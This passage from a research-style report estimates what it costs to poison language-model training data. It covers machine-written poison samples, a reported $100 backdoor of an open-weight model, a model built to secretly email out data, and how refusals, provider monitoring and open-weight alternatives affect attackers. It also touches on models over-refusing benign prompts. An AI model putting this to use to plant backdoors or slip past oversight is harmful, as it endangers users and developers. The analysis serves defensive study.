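A developer can screen most fine-tuning sets for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The attacker's costs are harder to estimate because the published figures cover different parts of them, and the most careful cost model comes from research on propaganda. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) asked whether language models save money for people who run influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion online. The paper covers short social-media posts, not training data, but its central comparison, between a person who writes every text and a person who picks from a model's drafts, applies to anyone who needs a lot of plausible writing.

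### Musser's model

The letters in Musser's model have different meanings from those in the earlier cost formula. Here *w* is a writer's hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts the writer finishes in an hour, so a handwritten post costs *w*/*L*.

A person working with a model prompts it, reads the drafts and throws out the bad ones. The review speed-up, α, is how many times faster the person can obtain and check a draft than write a post from scratch. The usable share, *p*, is the fraction of drafts that are good enough to post, if necessary after a light edit. The inference cost, *IC*, is the cost of running the model for one draft. Each draft therefore costs *w*/(α*L*) in labour plus *IC*, and the person has to go through 1/*p* drafts on average to find a usable one. Working with the model is cheaper when

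(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

Running a model costs so little compared with labour that this condition is roughly α > 1/*p*. Someone who can check a draft five times as fast as they can write one saves money if more than about one draft in five is usable.

Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. The average cost of a handwritten post over those ranges is $0.44. Suppose α is 5 and *IC* is $0.01. Checking a draft then costs $0.088 in labour, and running the model brings the total to $0.098 per draft. The model breaks even when about 22% of drafts are usable (0.098/0.44). If half are usable, each usable post costs about $0.20, roughly 55% less than a handwritten one.

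The saving is 1 − *p̂*/*p*, where *p* is the usable share and *p̂* is the break-even share. Once a model is fairly reliable, a better one saves the operator little more on each post. In this example, raising the usable share from 25% to 50% lifts the saving from 11% to 55%, but raising it from 75% to 100% lifts the saving only from 70% to 78%.

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges. On average, a model became worth using when about 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Musser estimates a saving of up to 70% for a highly reliable model. For a campaign of 10 million posts with three-quarters of the drafts usable, the average saving was about $3 million, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

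The worked example breaks even slightly earlier, at 22%, because it uses the average cost of a handwritten post. Some of the random draws combine low wages with fast writers, which makes the cost of running the model larger relative to the cost of labour.

Almost all the uncertainty about the break-even point comes from α. Nobody had measured it for propaganda, so Musser used a range of 2 to 10, which roughly matches studies of programmers who accept or reject a model's suggestions. Inference cost has little effect, so the result doesn't depend much on 2023 token prices. Accurately measuring how fast people review drafts would improve the model far more than updating the prices.

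The usable share also depends on the task. A language model that writes good short posts may do worse on long articles, and a reviewer who edits more heavily raises *p* but lowers α. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that poor writing is unlikely to keep *p* low for short texts. Refusals are more likely to do so. The cost model also assumes that operators choose the cheapest method. Musser doubts that they always do, since some may prefer a familiar or convenient tool.

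If the operator drops the reviewer, a post costs only about a cent for inference, about 98% less than a handwritten one. Musser thought most campaigns would keep a person involved because the quality and consistency of the posts matter. Poisoning may need less human attention. In AutoBackdoor and *Phantom Transfer*, language models both wrote and checked the samples, so each sample cost little more than running the models.

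### The price of a few hundred samples

Musser assumes about 40 tokens per post, so human writing at $0.44 per post costs about $11 per thousand tokens. The paper lists 2023 prices of $0.06 per thousand tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $0.015 for a model from the AI company Cohere. Human writing therefore cost roughly 180 to 730 times as much, even at the low wages reported for Russian operations.

The table applies these rates to amounts of poison from the earlier experiments. It uses an assumed 500 tokens per fine-tuning sample and the actual token totals for the pretraining documents. The last column uses an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

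| Amount of poison | Tokens | By hand | Model at $60 per million | Model at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 samples (*PoisonForge*) | 5,000 | $55 | $0.30 | under $0.01 |
| 90 samples (Souly and colleagues, answers in German) | 45,000 | $495 | $2.70 | about $0.05 |
| 1,000 samples (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 500,000 | $5,500 | $30 | $0.50 |
| 0.01% of pretraining text (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) | 10 million | $110,000 | $600 | $10 |
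| 0.1% of pretraining text (same study) | 100 million | $1.1 million | $6,000 | $100 |

These costs cover one draft of each sample, with no rejects and no human review. The figures in the handwritten column would be several times higher at the wages of a skilled writer in a rich country. For instance, at $30 an hour and 1,000 tokens an hour, the 90 samples would cost $1,350.

Even so, an attacker could already afford to write 90 samples by hand. At Musser's rates, that would take one person perhaps two weeks, and people have spent far more than that on propaganda and fraud. Where a few dozen or a few hundred samples are enough, cheap generation saves money, but the attack was already possible without it.

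A large percentage saving can still be a small sum. In the earlier hypothetical example, the attacker placed 200 samples at $4 each. If each sample is 500 tokens long, writing it by hand costs $5.50 at Musser's rates, and the whole attempt costs $1,900. A model that writes the samples for $0.03 each cuts the total to $806, a saving of 58%, or about $1,100. Having to spend that much more is unlikely to have been what was stopping anyone with a serious motive.

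The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in pretraining were longer than the fine-tuning samples in the table and totaled about 420,000 tokens. Generating that much text would cost about $25 at GPT-4's 2023 price, or $0.42 at $1 per million tokens. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because no language model wrote those documents.

### Volume, variety and fluency

Writing the 100 million tokens at the bottom of the table by hand would cost over a million dollars at Russian propaganda wages. At a thousand tokens an hour, it would take 50 people about 50 weeks, working 40 hours a week. A model can produce the same amount of text for between $100 and $6,000. An attack on that scale was once realistic only for a large organisation, but writing the text is no longer the obstacle for smaller attackers.

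A small attack can also require a lot of writing if few samples survive. If one sample in a hundred gets through, an attacker who needs 90 in training has to produce 9,000. Writing them by hand would cost nearly $50,000, while generating them with a model at GPT-4's 2023 price would cost $270. A filter that removes most poisoned samples therefore adds much less to the cost of writing than it used to, although it still raises the cost of placement.

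The cost of variety is harder to estimate. People who have to produce a lot of propaganda often copy and paste, and Musser notes that repeated text has been an important way of identifying coordinated campaigns. The manual cost in his cost model already allows for some copying, because it is based on the number of posts that real operators had to produce in a shift. The cost model therefore compares partly recycled human text with newly written machine text. A poisoner who recycled text in the same way would risk losing samples to deduplication. A fair comparison would include the cost of paying people to word every sample differently, which would make the language model's advantage larger than the table suggests.

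The cost model also leaves out the value of better writing, so it understates how much a language model helps an attacker who writes English poorly. Musser points to the stilted phrasing and mistranslated idioms that have exposed propagandists writing in a foreign language, and expects language models to make fewer such mistakes. Without a language model, an attacker with poor English would need to hire someone to write a convincing answer, whereas a fluent writer would mostly save time by using one. However, the earlier comparisons of machine-written and cruder poison found only weak evidence that better writing reduces the number of samples needed.

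Some ways of using a model have a fixed cost that a small attack may not recover. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator spends $600 to fine-tune an open model until 85% of its drafts are usable. With the other values from the worked example, a post then costs about $0.12 instead of $0.44, so the $600 is recovered after roughly 1,850 posts. Someone who needs 90 short samples would spend less by using an existing model as it is or writing them by hand. In Musser's calculations, training a model from scratch for $4.6 million made sense only for campaigns of about 410 million posts or more, far more than the number of samples in any poisoning experiment described here.

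The $600 is the cost of training the generator. It excludes the cost of training the model the attacker hopes to corrupt, which the victim normally pays.

### The $100 model

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software-security company Semgrep, had poisoned an AI model for under $100 in about an hour. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, put the price in the headline. The figure comes from a real attack, but not one on a dataset.

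Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, describes the test in more detail. Paxton-Fear first trained an open-weight model to use a different style of writing code, which it kept using even when she told it to go back to the usual format. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a security flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The flaw kept appearing in response to new requests, including requests about unfamiliar subjects. Antipov calls this a backdoor, but he describes the model producing the flaw regularly and doesn't mention a trigger.

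*PoisonForge* also used ten poisoned samples, but it mixed them with ordinary ones, as an outsider's samples would be. Paxton-Fear, by contrast, controlled the whole training run, so she could choose the settings and, if a run failed, change something and try again.

Paxton-Fear's ten short examples cost almost nothing to write, so presumably most of her $100 went on computing time for training and testing. Someone who plants samples in a public dataset leaves that expense to the victim but has to pay to place the samples, which Paxton-Fear did not do. Her figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the cost of poisoning a dataset.

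The $100 is also not the full cost of attacking people with an altered model, because somebody has to download and use it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) distinguishes between introducing a backdoor through the training data and hosting a maliciously altered version of a finished model. Getting a dataset or a model adopted takes effort, and the $100 doesn't include that expense in either case. The same applies to another experiment that Antipov describes, in which David Kaplan of the company Origin made a model that secretly emailed out data while working on drug-development tasks.

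The figure may be more informative as a rough price for testing samples. An attacker could train a small open model on them to see whether they work before trying to place them anywhere. At under $100 a run, that would be cheap compared with wasting a successful placement on samples that don't work. But a test on one model is weak evidence about another, since results in the experiments differed widely between models and training settings.

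Paxton-Fear also said that larger models were easier to alter than small ones. This is consistent with the modest effect of size that Bowen and colleagues found within model families, but an informal test with so few runs adds little to their evidence from 24 models.

### Medical misinformation

The cost of good writing might matter more for medical models. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a 2025 study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* showed that medical language models are susceptible to deliberately manipulated training data.

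False medical articles are harder to write than political posts. A layperson would work slowly or have to hire someone with medical knowledge, which in Musser's terms means a lower *L* or a higher *w*. If each article takes an hour at $50, then 250 articles cost $12,500, and a model that writes them for a few cents each saves much more than it does on short posts. The savings shrink if an expert has to check the drafts, because the expert's time again becomes the main cost. However, an attacker who wants false claims has less reason to pay for accuracy and may only need the articles to sound plausible.

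### What placement adds

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders add to web pages would end up in pretraining data in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They simulated the additions instead of posting on live sites, and measured the attacker's effort in attempts, not dollars. An attempt on a randomly chosen page had a 0.13% chance of reaching the final corpus. On that estimate, poisoning 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts, and they give a range of 100,000 to a million to allow for lower odds.

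The attacker would need to write texts only for pages with comments, which made up 3.4% of the sample. About 4% of the texts added to those pages survived extraction and filtering, so the attacker would need to write about 6,300 to get 250 through. The simulated texts averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens, which makes about 315,000 tokens in all. Writing them by hand would cost about $3,500 at Musser's rates, and generating them with a model would cost $19 at GPT-4's 2023 price.

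A language model would therefore save this attacker at most a few thousand dollars on writing. The attacker would still have to find the pages, post at scale and get past whatever protections the sites have. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that protections not visible in the saved pages could make their estimate of the opportunities too high. Each text that a site blocks means more attempts, which take extra time and accounts regardless of the token price. Musser makes a similar point about propaganda, where maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

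The target of 250 may be too low for this kind of text. It comes from the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which the planted documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. A 50-token comment is a small part of the page around it, and 250 comments contain only 12,500 tokens, about 3% of the poisoned text in the original experiment. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need more comments, and the cost of placing them would rise in proportion.

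None of this gives a price for placing samples in a fine-tuning corpus. A developer may choose a few datasets by name instead of collecting billions of pages, so an attacker might have to spend a few weeks making a dataset that developers find useful, and most of its contents would have to be good. A language model could help write that harmless material too. If an attacker has to supply 10,000 good examples to get 100 poisoned ones adopted, the good examples are 99% of the writing. At 500 tokens each, they would cost about $55,000 to write by hand and $300 to generate at GPT-4's 2023 price, so the largest saving from machine-written text may well be on the samples that contain no poison.

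## Evidence on whether refusals raise the attacker's costs

The price estimates so far assume that the attacker has a model that will write the samples. If a company sells access to the model, the model can refuse individual requests. The company can also monitor an account over weeks or months for patterns that no single request would reveal, ban the account, and try to identify who was behind it.

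Each safeguard affects a different part of the previous section's cost model. As Musser describes them, refusals lower the share of usable drafts, monitoring raises the chance of detection, and bans raise the penalty for being detected. Monitoring and bans don't affect someone who runs a downloaded model privately, but refusals may, because developers can also train open-weight models to decline harmful requests, although this was less common in 2023.

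### What a refusal responds to

A model refuses when it recognises harm in the request or in the answer it would have to write, but many poisoned samples contain nothing recognisably harmful. The brand samples in AutoPoison were ordinary answers that mentioned a restaurant chain, and a request for such text looks much like a request for advertising copy. For AutoPoison's other behaviour, the planted samples were polite refusals of harmless requests, so a generator that declines to answer has supplied roughly what the attacker wanted.

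The table applies this reasoning to behaviours from the earlier experiments. The last column is a judgement based on the content of the samples, because these studies did not measure refusals.

| Planted behaviour | What one sample contains | Visible harm to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting a brand | A relevant answer that names the brand | None |
| Refusing harmless requests | A polite refusal with a reason | None |
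| Answering in German | A translated answer | None |
| Hidden preference (*Phantom Transfer*) | A short, ordinary answer | None |
| Writing insecure code | Code with a security flaw | Sometimes |
| Complying with harmful requests | A dangerous question and its answer | Usually |

In the filtering tests, model judges missed nearly all of the most fluent poisoned samples. Unlike those judges, a generator can also use the request itself to decide whether to refuse, but a request to mention a product or recommend one company over another reveals little about where the text will end up.

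Refusals matter more when the samples are openly harmful. For the backdoor that made models comply with dangerous requests, Souly and colleagues obtained harmful answers from a commercial model despite its safeguards. For the language-switching backdoor, they had the same model translate ordinary answers into German, which no safety policy would forbid. Experiments by Tan and colleagues showed that poisoned samples can teach a harmful behaviour without containing harmful text.

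Occasional refusals would add little to the attacker's costs. If a model refused nine requests in ten at random, and each refusal cost as much as a full answer, generating 90 samples at GPT-4's 2023 price would cost $27 instead of $2.70. Writing them by hand would cost $495. Refusals become expensive when they are consistent, so that retrying doesn't help, or when a person has to spend time on each one.

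A limited search of the literature found no study that measures how often models refuse to write poisoned training samples. The closest figures come from *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested five models on the same biological research prompts, with 180 trials per model for each framing. With the standard framing, two models refused 81% and 97% of the time, and the other three refused less than 1% of the time. Changing only the framing moved one model's refusal rate from 0% to 87%.

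Developers are unusually cautious about biology, so refusal rates for brand mentions would probably be far lower than for biology. The spread in refusal rates between models matters more to an attacker than the average, because an attacker who can choose among several adequate models needs only one that complies. *RefusalBench* also found that the model that refused most often turned down 92% of the prompts the study classed as benign. A provider that refused all requests to mention a product in order to block promotional poison would turn away a lot of honest marketing work.

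### Swapping the generator

A small test in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* provides the most direct evidence on whether an attacker needs a commercial model. The researchers repeated AutoPoison's brand attack with Llama-2-chat-13B, a much smaller open-weight model, in place of GPT-3.5-turbo. They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on a dataset in which 5% of the answers were poisoned. The smaller generator had a comparable effect on how often the trained model mentioned the brand.

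Losing access to GPT-3.5-turbo would therefore have hindered an attacker little in this test. But this is one old test, with one kind of content, one victim model and one poison rate. The 5% poison rate put 2,600 poisoned samples in the training set, enough that a somewhat weaker generator might do no worse. Differences between generators might appear with fewer samples, or with content that is harder to write, such as working code or medical articles.

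The test also doesn't measure how much refusals add to the attacker's costs, because neither model had an obvious reason to refuse. It shows that a substitute was good enough for harmless-looking text. The paper acknowledges that a generator doesn't always follow the attacker's instructions, but its main results don't separate refusals from other failures. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model for openly harmful samples may also encounter refusals, and no comparable experiment shows how much they would reduce the supply of usable samples.

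### What monitoring can cost

Musser worked out when monitoring would make a commercial model too expensive for propagandists. The calculation assumes that each output has the same probability, λ, of exposing the account. After each detection the operator pays a penalty, *P*, to get a new account, and the process starts again. To get *n* usable posts from a model whose usable share is *p*, the operator has to generate *n*/*p* drafts. The expected cost of being caught is therefore

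*P* × λ × *n*/*p*.

Refusals and other unusable drafts also raise the risk of detection, because the operator has to send more requests to replace them, and each request gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

Musser sets the penalty for detection at half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average at the wages reported for Russian operations. He concedes that this may be generous. If the operator's only alternative is to pay human writers, monitoring has little effect when the chance of detection is below about 0.1% per output. Monitoring costs the operator more as that chance rises from 0.1% to 1%, and somewhere between 1% and 10% it becomes cheaper to use human writers instead of the model. For a model whose drafts are usable three-quarters of the time, this switch happens at 4% on average, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 12%.

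An open-weight alternative changes this sharply, because monitoring cannot raise the operator's costs by more than the cost of switching. The table continues the earlier worked example, in which a draft costs $0.098. If 75% of the commercial model's drafts are usable, a usable post costs $0.131 before any penalties.

| Operator's alternative | Cost per usable post | Most that monitoring can add over 10 million posts |
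|---|---|---|
| Human writers | $0.44 | about $3.1 million |
| Open-weight model, 90% as reliable | $0.145 | about $145,000 |
| Open-weight model, equally reliable | $0.131 | nothing |

Musser's simulations give similar results. When human writers are the only alternative, the most that monitoring can add to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign ranges from under $1 million to about $3.5 million, depending on the model's reliability. If the operator can also use an open-weight model that performs 90% as well, and both models produce usable drafts more than half the time, the maximum falls below $250,000. The added cost reaches this maximum at a detection probability of about 0.2% per output. Better detection adds nothing, because the operator will already have switched to the open-weight model. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives a higher maximum of $740,000 for a similar pair of models,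 but this is inconsistent with the paper's own formula, which yields about $96,000.

These figures leave out the cost of setting up an open-weight model. Musser finds that if an operator must spend the $600 on fine-tuning to match a commercial model, and each output from the commercial model has a 0.1% chance of detection, switching to the open-weight model saves money only above roughly 130,000 outputs (95% interval 38,000 to 420,000). For a smaller operation, it is cheaper to stay with the commercial service and accept the monitoring. Most of the poisoning attacks described earlier use far fewer outputs than that. But the AutoPoison comparison suggests that an existing chat model can be enough for simple samples, in which case the operator may not need to spend the $600.

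If a provider had a 4% chance of detecting each output, an attacker who needs only 100 samples would be caught four times on average and would have a 98% chance of being caught at least once. Four penalties come to about $27, far less than the cost of writing the samples by hand. That wouldn't stop an attacker who minds only the lost time, but the risk of detection would deter one who must avoid notice. If the chance of detection per output were 0.1%, which may be closer to the truth for harmless-looking text, the attacker would have about a 90% chance of finishing without being caught.

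Musser's penalty therefore leaves out public exposure, which may be the most important risk to the attacker. A company that plants favourable mentions of its own product has more to lose from a public report than from a closed account. Monitoring can also detect patterns across requests that aren't visible when a model refuses a single one. One request for an answer that mentions a brand is unremarkable, but hundreds of unrelated questions with the same brand in every answer are at least odd. Even so, a reviewer might reasonably take them for a marketing project.

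### What providers have caught

The 2026 OpenAI threat reports described here cover propaganda and fraud, not poisoned training data. As with poisoning, users in these cases ask for large amounts of plausible text, and each piece often looks harmless on its own.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The posts investigators found online did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user's reports also described teams running open-weight models on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

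The refusal may have delayed the campaign, but by about two weeks at most. Social-media platforms seem to have done more damage. According to the user, the platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The posts OpenAI found had drawn almost no attention.

The same report includes further evidence that distribution matters more than text. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven short posts in one batch, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views and another got 57. OpenAI attributes the gap mainly to the accounts' follower counts. A poisoner faces a similar constraint, since samples have no effect until somebody trains on them.

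Models refuse requests because of their content, as two accounts of OpenAI's findings from June 2026 illustrate. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reports that the company's models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, for users who wanted insulting comments about him. FOX 10 Phoenix's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* describes requests for comments and images arguing that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. Many people sincerely hold that view, so the text gave a model little reason to refuse. OpenAI banned the operators' accounts.

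In August 2026, OpenAI reported that investigating some AI-generated social media posts had led it to a much broader Russian operation, built around a website of copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts. A refusal could not have uncovered the operation, because the connections were not visible within any one conversation.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two more networks whose accounts the company banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. They reached the service even though OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and pitch them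 to editors.

These bans came only after nearly 100 articles had appeared under the Iranian operators' false names, the earliest in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. Antoniuk does not report when OpenAI first noticed the accounts, so the delay in detection is unknown. A platform can delete a post when it learns who wrote it, but a developer who has already trained on a poisoned sample has to retrain the model or try to remove the behaviour, so a similar delay would matter a great deal for poisoning.

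Threat reports also can't supply a value for λ. They describe users a provider caught, but not how many it missed or how many outputs got through before each detection. They also can't show how many people gave up after a refusal, because those people had no campaign for the provider to report.

### Why safeguards may still help

The economic argument against safeguards assumes that attackers look for alternatives, and Musser uses the history of deepfakes to give a reason to doubt this. Analysts in the late 2010s expected a wave of Russian deepfakes, but faked images and video remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed. Ease of use may matter more than capability to people running such operations. If so, a refusal or a quick ban could lead someone to give up the idea entirely, even if they could download a suitable open-weight model.

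Some operators stay with monitored services when they have alternatives. FOX 10 Phoenix quoted a comment on the irony that two China-linked operations used American AI, rather than Chinese models, to write about American AI. The operators may have preferred the quality or already known the product, but their choice gave OpenAI a chance to see what they were doing.

Refusals can also expose careless users. According to Musser, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's stock refusal message in 2023, presumably because nobody had read the output first. An attacker who generates training samples automatically without checking them could make the same mistake, and a developer can easily search for stock phrases.

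The records that users leave may be more useful than the refusals. Operators often use commercial chatbots for office work as well as propaganda. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which helped reveal campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. In a romance-scam case from the February report, OpenAI found users in Cambodia who identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no such records with a provider.

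Providers could also label machine-written text, but this is less promising. Musser notes that users could easily remove the watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in a model's output) available in 2023. Researchers were trying to give open-weight models watermarks that would survive fine-tuning. Watermarks are also less useful for detecting poisoned instruction data than for detecting propaganda. A supposedly personal comment is suspicious if a machine wrote it, but developers deliberately train on other models' answers, so a watermark in instruction data proves very little.

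Stored conversations could be more useful for tracing poison. In the Rybar case, OpenAI found exact matches between comments ChatGPT had generated and posts on X and Telegram. A provider could, in principle, search public datasets for poisoned samples its model had generated and warn their maintainers. But it would first have to recognise the poisoning attempt, and exact matching would be less reliable if the attacker edited the samples.

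## Measurements and reported cases from public datasets and the web

Refusals and bans affect how an attacker gets samples written, but the attacker must also get them into somebody else's training data. Most of the experiments described so far did not test that step. Measurements of real datasets give some idea of how hard it is. The best ones cover images and encyclopedia articles rather than instructions, so they apply only partly to fine-tuning data.

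### The price of lapsed web addresses

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get altered material into ten widely used datasets. Hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could. The ten datasets pair images with captions or with people's names. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers publish a list of web addresses instead of the images, and each user downloads the images, sometimes years later. Whoever controls an address at that point decides what the user receives, and some of the domains had expired and were for sale.

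At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, would have cost at most $60 a year. That is about 40,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. The table shows what $1,000 could have bought in five of the datasets. The shares are minimum figures from the study, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
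|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | about 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | about 230,000 |

Carlini and colleagues conclude that older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed. That makes sense if an attack's success depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned. If it depends on the number of poisoned samples instead, the large recent datasets are more exposed, since $1,000 buys a few hundred images in PubFig and hundreds of thousands in the others released since 2021. Souly and colleagues argue more generally that a bigger corpus has more places to plant samples, while the number an attacker needs hardly changes.

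New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that together cost less than $1,000 to buy.

A lapsed domain is only useful to an attacker if people still download the dataset. To check, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Some of the largest datasets are also used to build smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, so a planted image could end up in a dataset with a different name and maintainer.

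The researchers also tested whether such control is enough to change a model. They replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M, using 1,000 planted images for each of 20 targets, and trained a model on it. They kept the original captions, because an attacker who controls only the image address can't change them. The model mistook six of ten chosen pictures for an object the researchers had picked. In a second test, a safety filter wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as indecent.

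The team limited itself to domains costing at most $1,000 in total for each set of ten targets. That is up to 10 cents an image, far more than the 0.15 cents above, because the captions had to suit the target. An attacker who needs particular samples may therefore pay much more than the lowest price, but 1,000 images for $100 would still be cheap. Machine-written text wouldn't reduce this cost, since the attacker doesn't have to write anything.

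### Wikipedia's snapshots

The second weakness involves text from Wikipedia, which asks people not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes complete copies of itself on a regular schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays permanently in any copy made before it is undone. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of editing records that an attacker could have changed 6.5% of the documents in an English Wikipedia snapshot.

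That figure does not account for limits on how fast one user can edit or bans on suspicious accounts, which the researchers expect would keep a real attacker well below it. On the other hand, it assumes only one attempt per article. In other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed, and developers of multilingual models tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

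Souly and colleagues later restated the estimate as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens (*Dolma*, 2024). The change from documents to tokens matters because a planted sentence leaves the rest of an article intact, so an attacker would have to replace whole articles to alter 6.5% of the tokens.

The 0.27% also looks too high. It would require Wikipedia to be about 4% of Dolma, or about 125 billion tokens. Carlini and colleagues put English Wikipedia at 1.5% of the Pile, an older corpus, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the Pile's size as 383 billion tokens, so Wikipedia is less than 6 billion tokens. On that basis, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 370 million tokens, or 0.012% of Dolma. A developer would have to repeat Wikipedia about twenty times in the training mix to reach 0.27%.

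If a fixed number of samples is enough, the correction makes little practical difference, because an attacker would need only a tiny part of the estimated amount. Even 370 million tokens is nearly 900 times as much text as the 250 documents that backdoored the pretrained models.

Some of this text also reaches fine-tuning data. Developers have built task datasets from Wikipedia, including WikiQA, a question-answering set with over 30,000 downloads, and WikiBio, a biography-writing set with over 19,000. The Amazon team also lists Wikipedia as a source for Rufus-Air. But later edits to Wikipedia don't change a dataset made from an old snapshot. To get into an instruction dataset, an edit has to be in the snapshot the dataset's makers use, in an article they select, and in a passage they keep.

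### Remedies and their limits

For datasets published as lists of addresses, the maintainer can also publish a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) for each image. The user's software then discards any file that no longer matches its hash. Two of the ten datasets already had hashes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six more added them, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

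The drawback is that harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who kept only the matching images would lose about 60% of those still online. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional for this reason. After the paper first appeared, three more large datasets were released without hashes.

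A conference reviewer objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks those checks. Both points seem fair. The weakness was elementary but had gone unfixed because adding the checks makes the data less useful.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. If this took 24 hours, it would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles against a randomly timed bad edit. Wikipedia could also hold back each snapshot and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Based on past editing speeds, waiting one day would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for waiting five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report whether Wikimedia changed its procedure.

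General web crawls are harder to protect, because there is no trusted original of a web page to compare with and often nobody reviews changes to it. Instruction datasets are easier to protect in one respect, because they usually come as complete files, so a developer doesn't depend on thousands of web addresses that may have changed owners. A hash can confirm that two developers have the same file, but it can't show whether the file was poisoned before its release.

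### What dataset audits record

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, lets users upload datasets, and some volunteer projects accept anonymous contributors. A developer who wants to know where such data came from has to combine information from several places. According to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), there are thousands of curated datasets for training models on particular tasks, with widely varying sources, creators and licensing terms. The Data Provenance Initiative, a project that catalogues these datasets, had annotators look for each dataset's licence in its academic paper, GitHub repository, Hugging Face page and website.

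*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a large corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text whose developers used that catalogue to choose datasets. They kept only datasets that were in English or code, contained no model-generated text, had an open licence according to the audit, and drew on original sources known to be in the public domain.

These criteria mainly establish whether a developer may use the data, and a planted sample in a properly licensed dataset would meet them. The rule against model-generated text comes closest to a defence against machine-written poison, but annotators apply it to whole datasets, based on what they can learn about how each one was made. A few hundred generated answers in a collection supposedly written by volunteers would not change its label.

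*TEDI* (2025) compares datasets by their documentation, including whether it mentions a licence, a purpose for collecting the data, an independent ethics review and an audit. Good documentation helps a developer who trusts the publisher, but it offers little protection against a dishonest publisher, who can fill in every field. A language model can write the documentation as easily as the samples. To be useful for security, the documentation would need to record who wrote each example, who approved it and whether anyone has changed it since.

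Public task data also spreads further than its publishers intend. The *Dolma* team searched its corpus for the test questions of well-known benchmarks and found over 90% of the test sets of four of them, including HumanEval, OpenAI's collection of programming problems. Presumably people had posted copies online. A widely copied instruction dataset could likewise end up in pretraining data without any developer choosing to include it.

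### From web page to instruction pair

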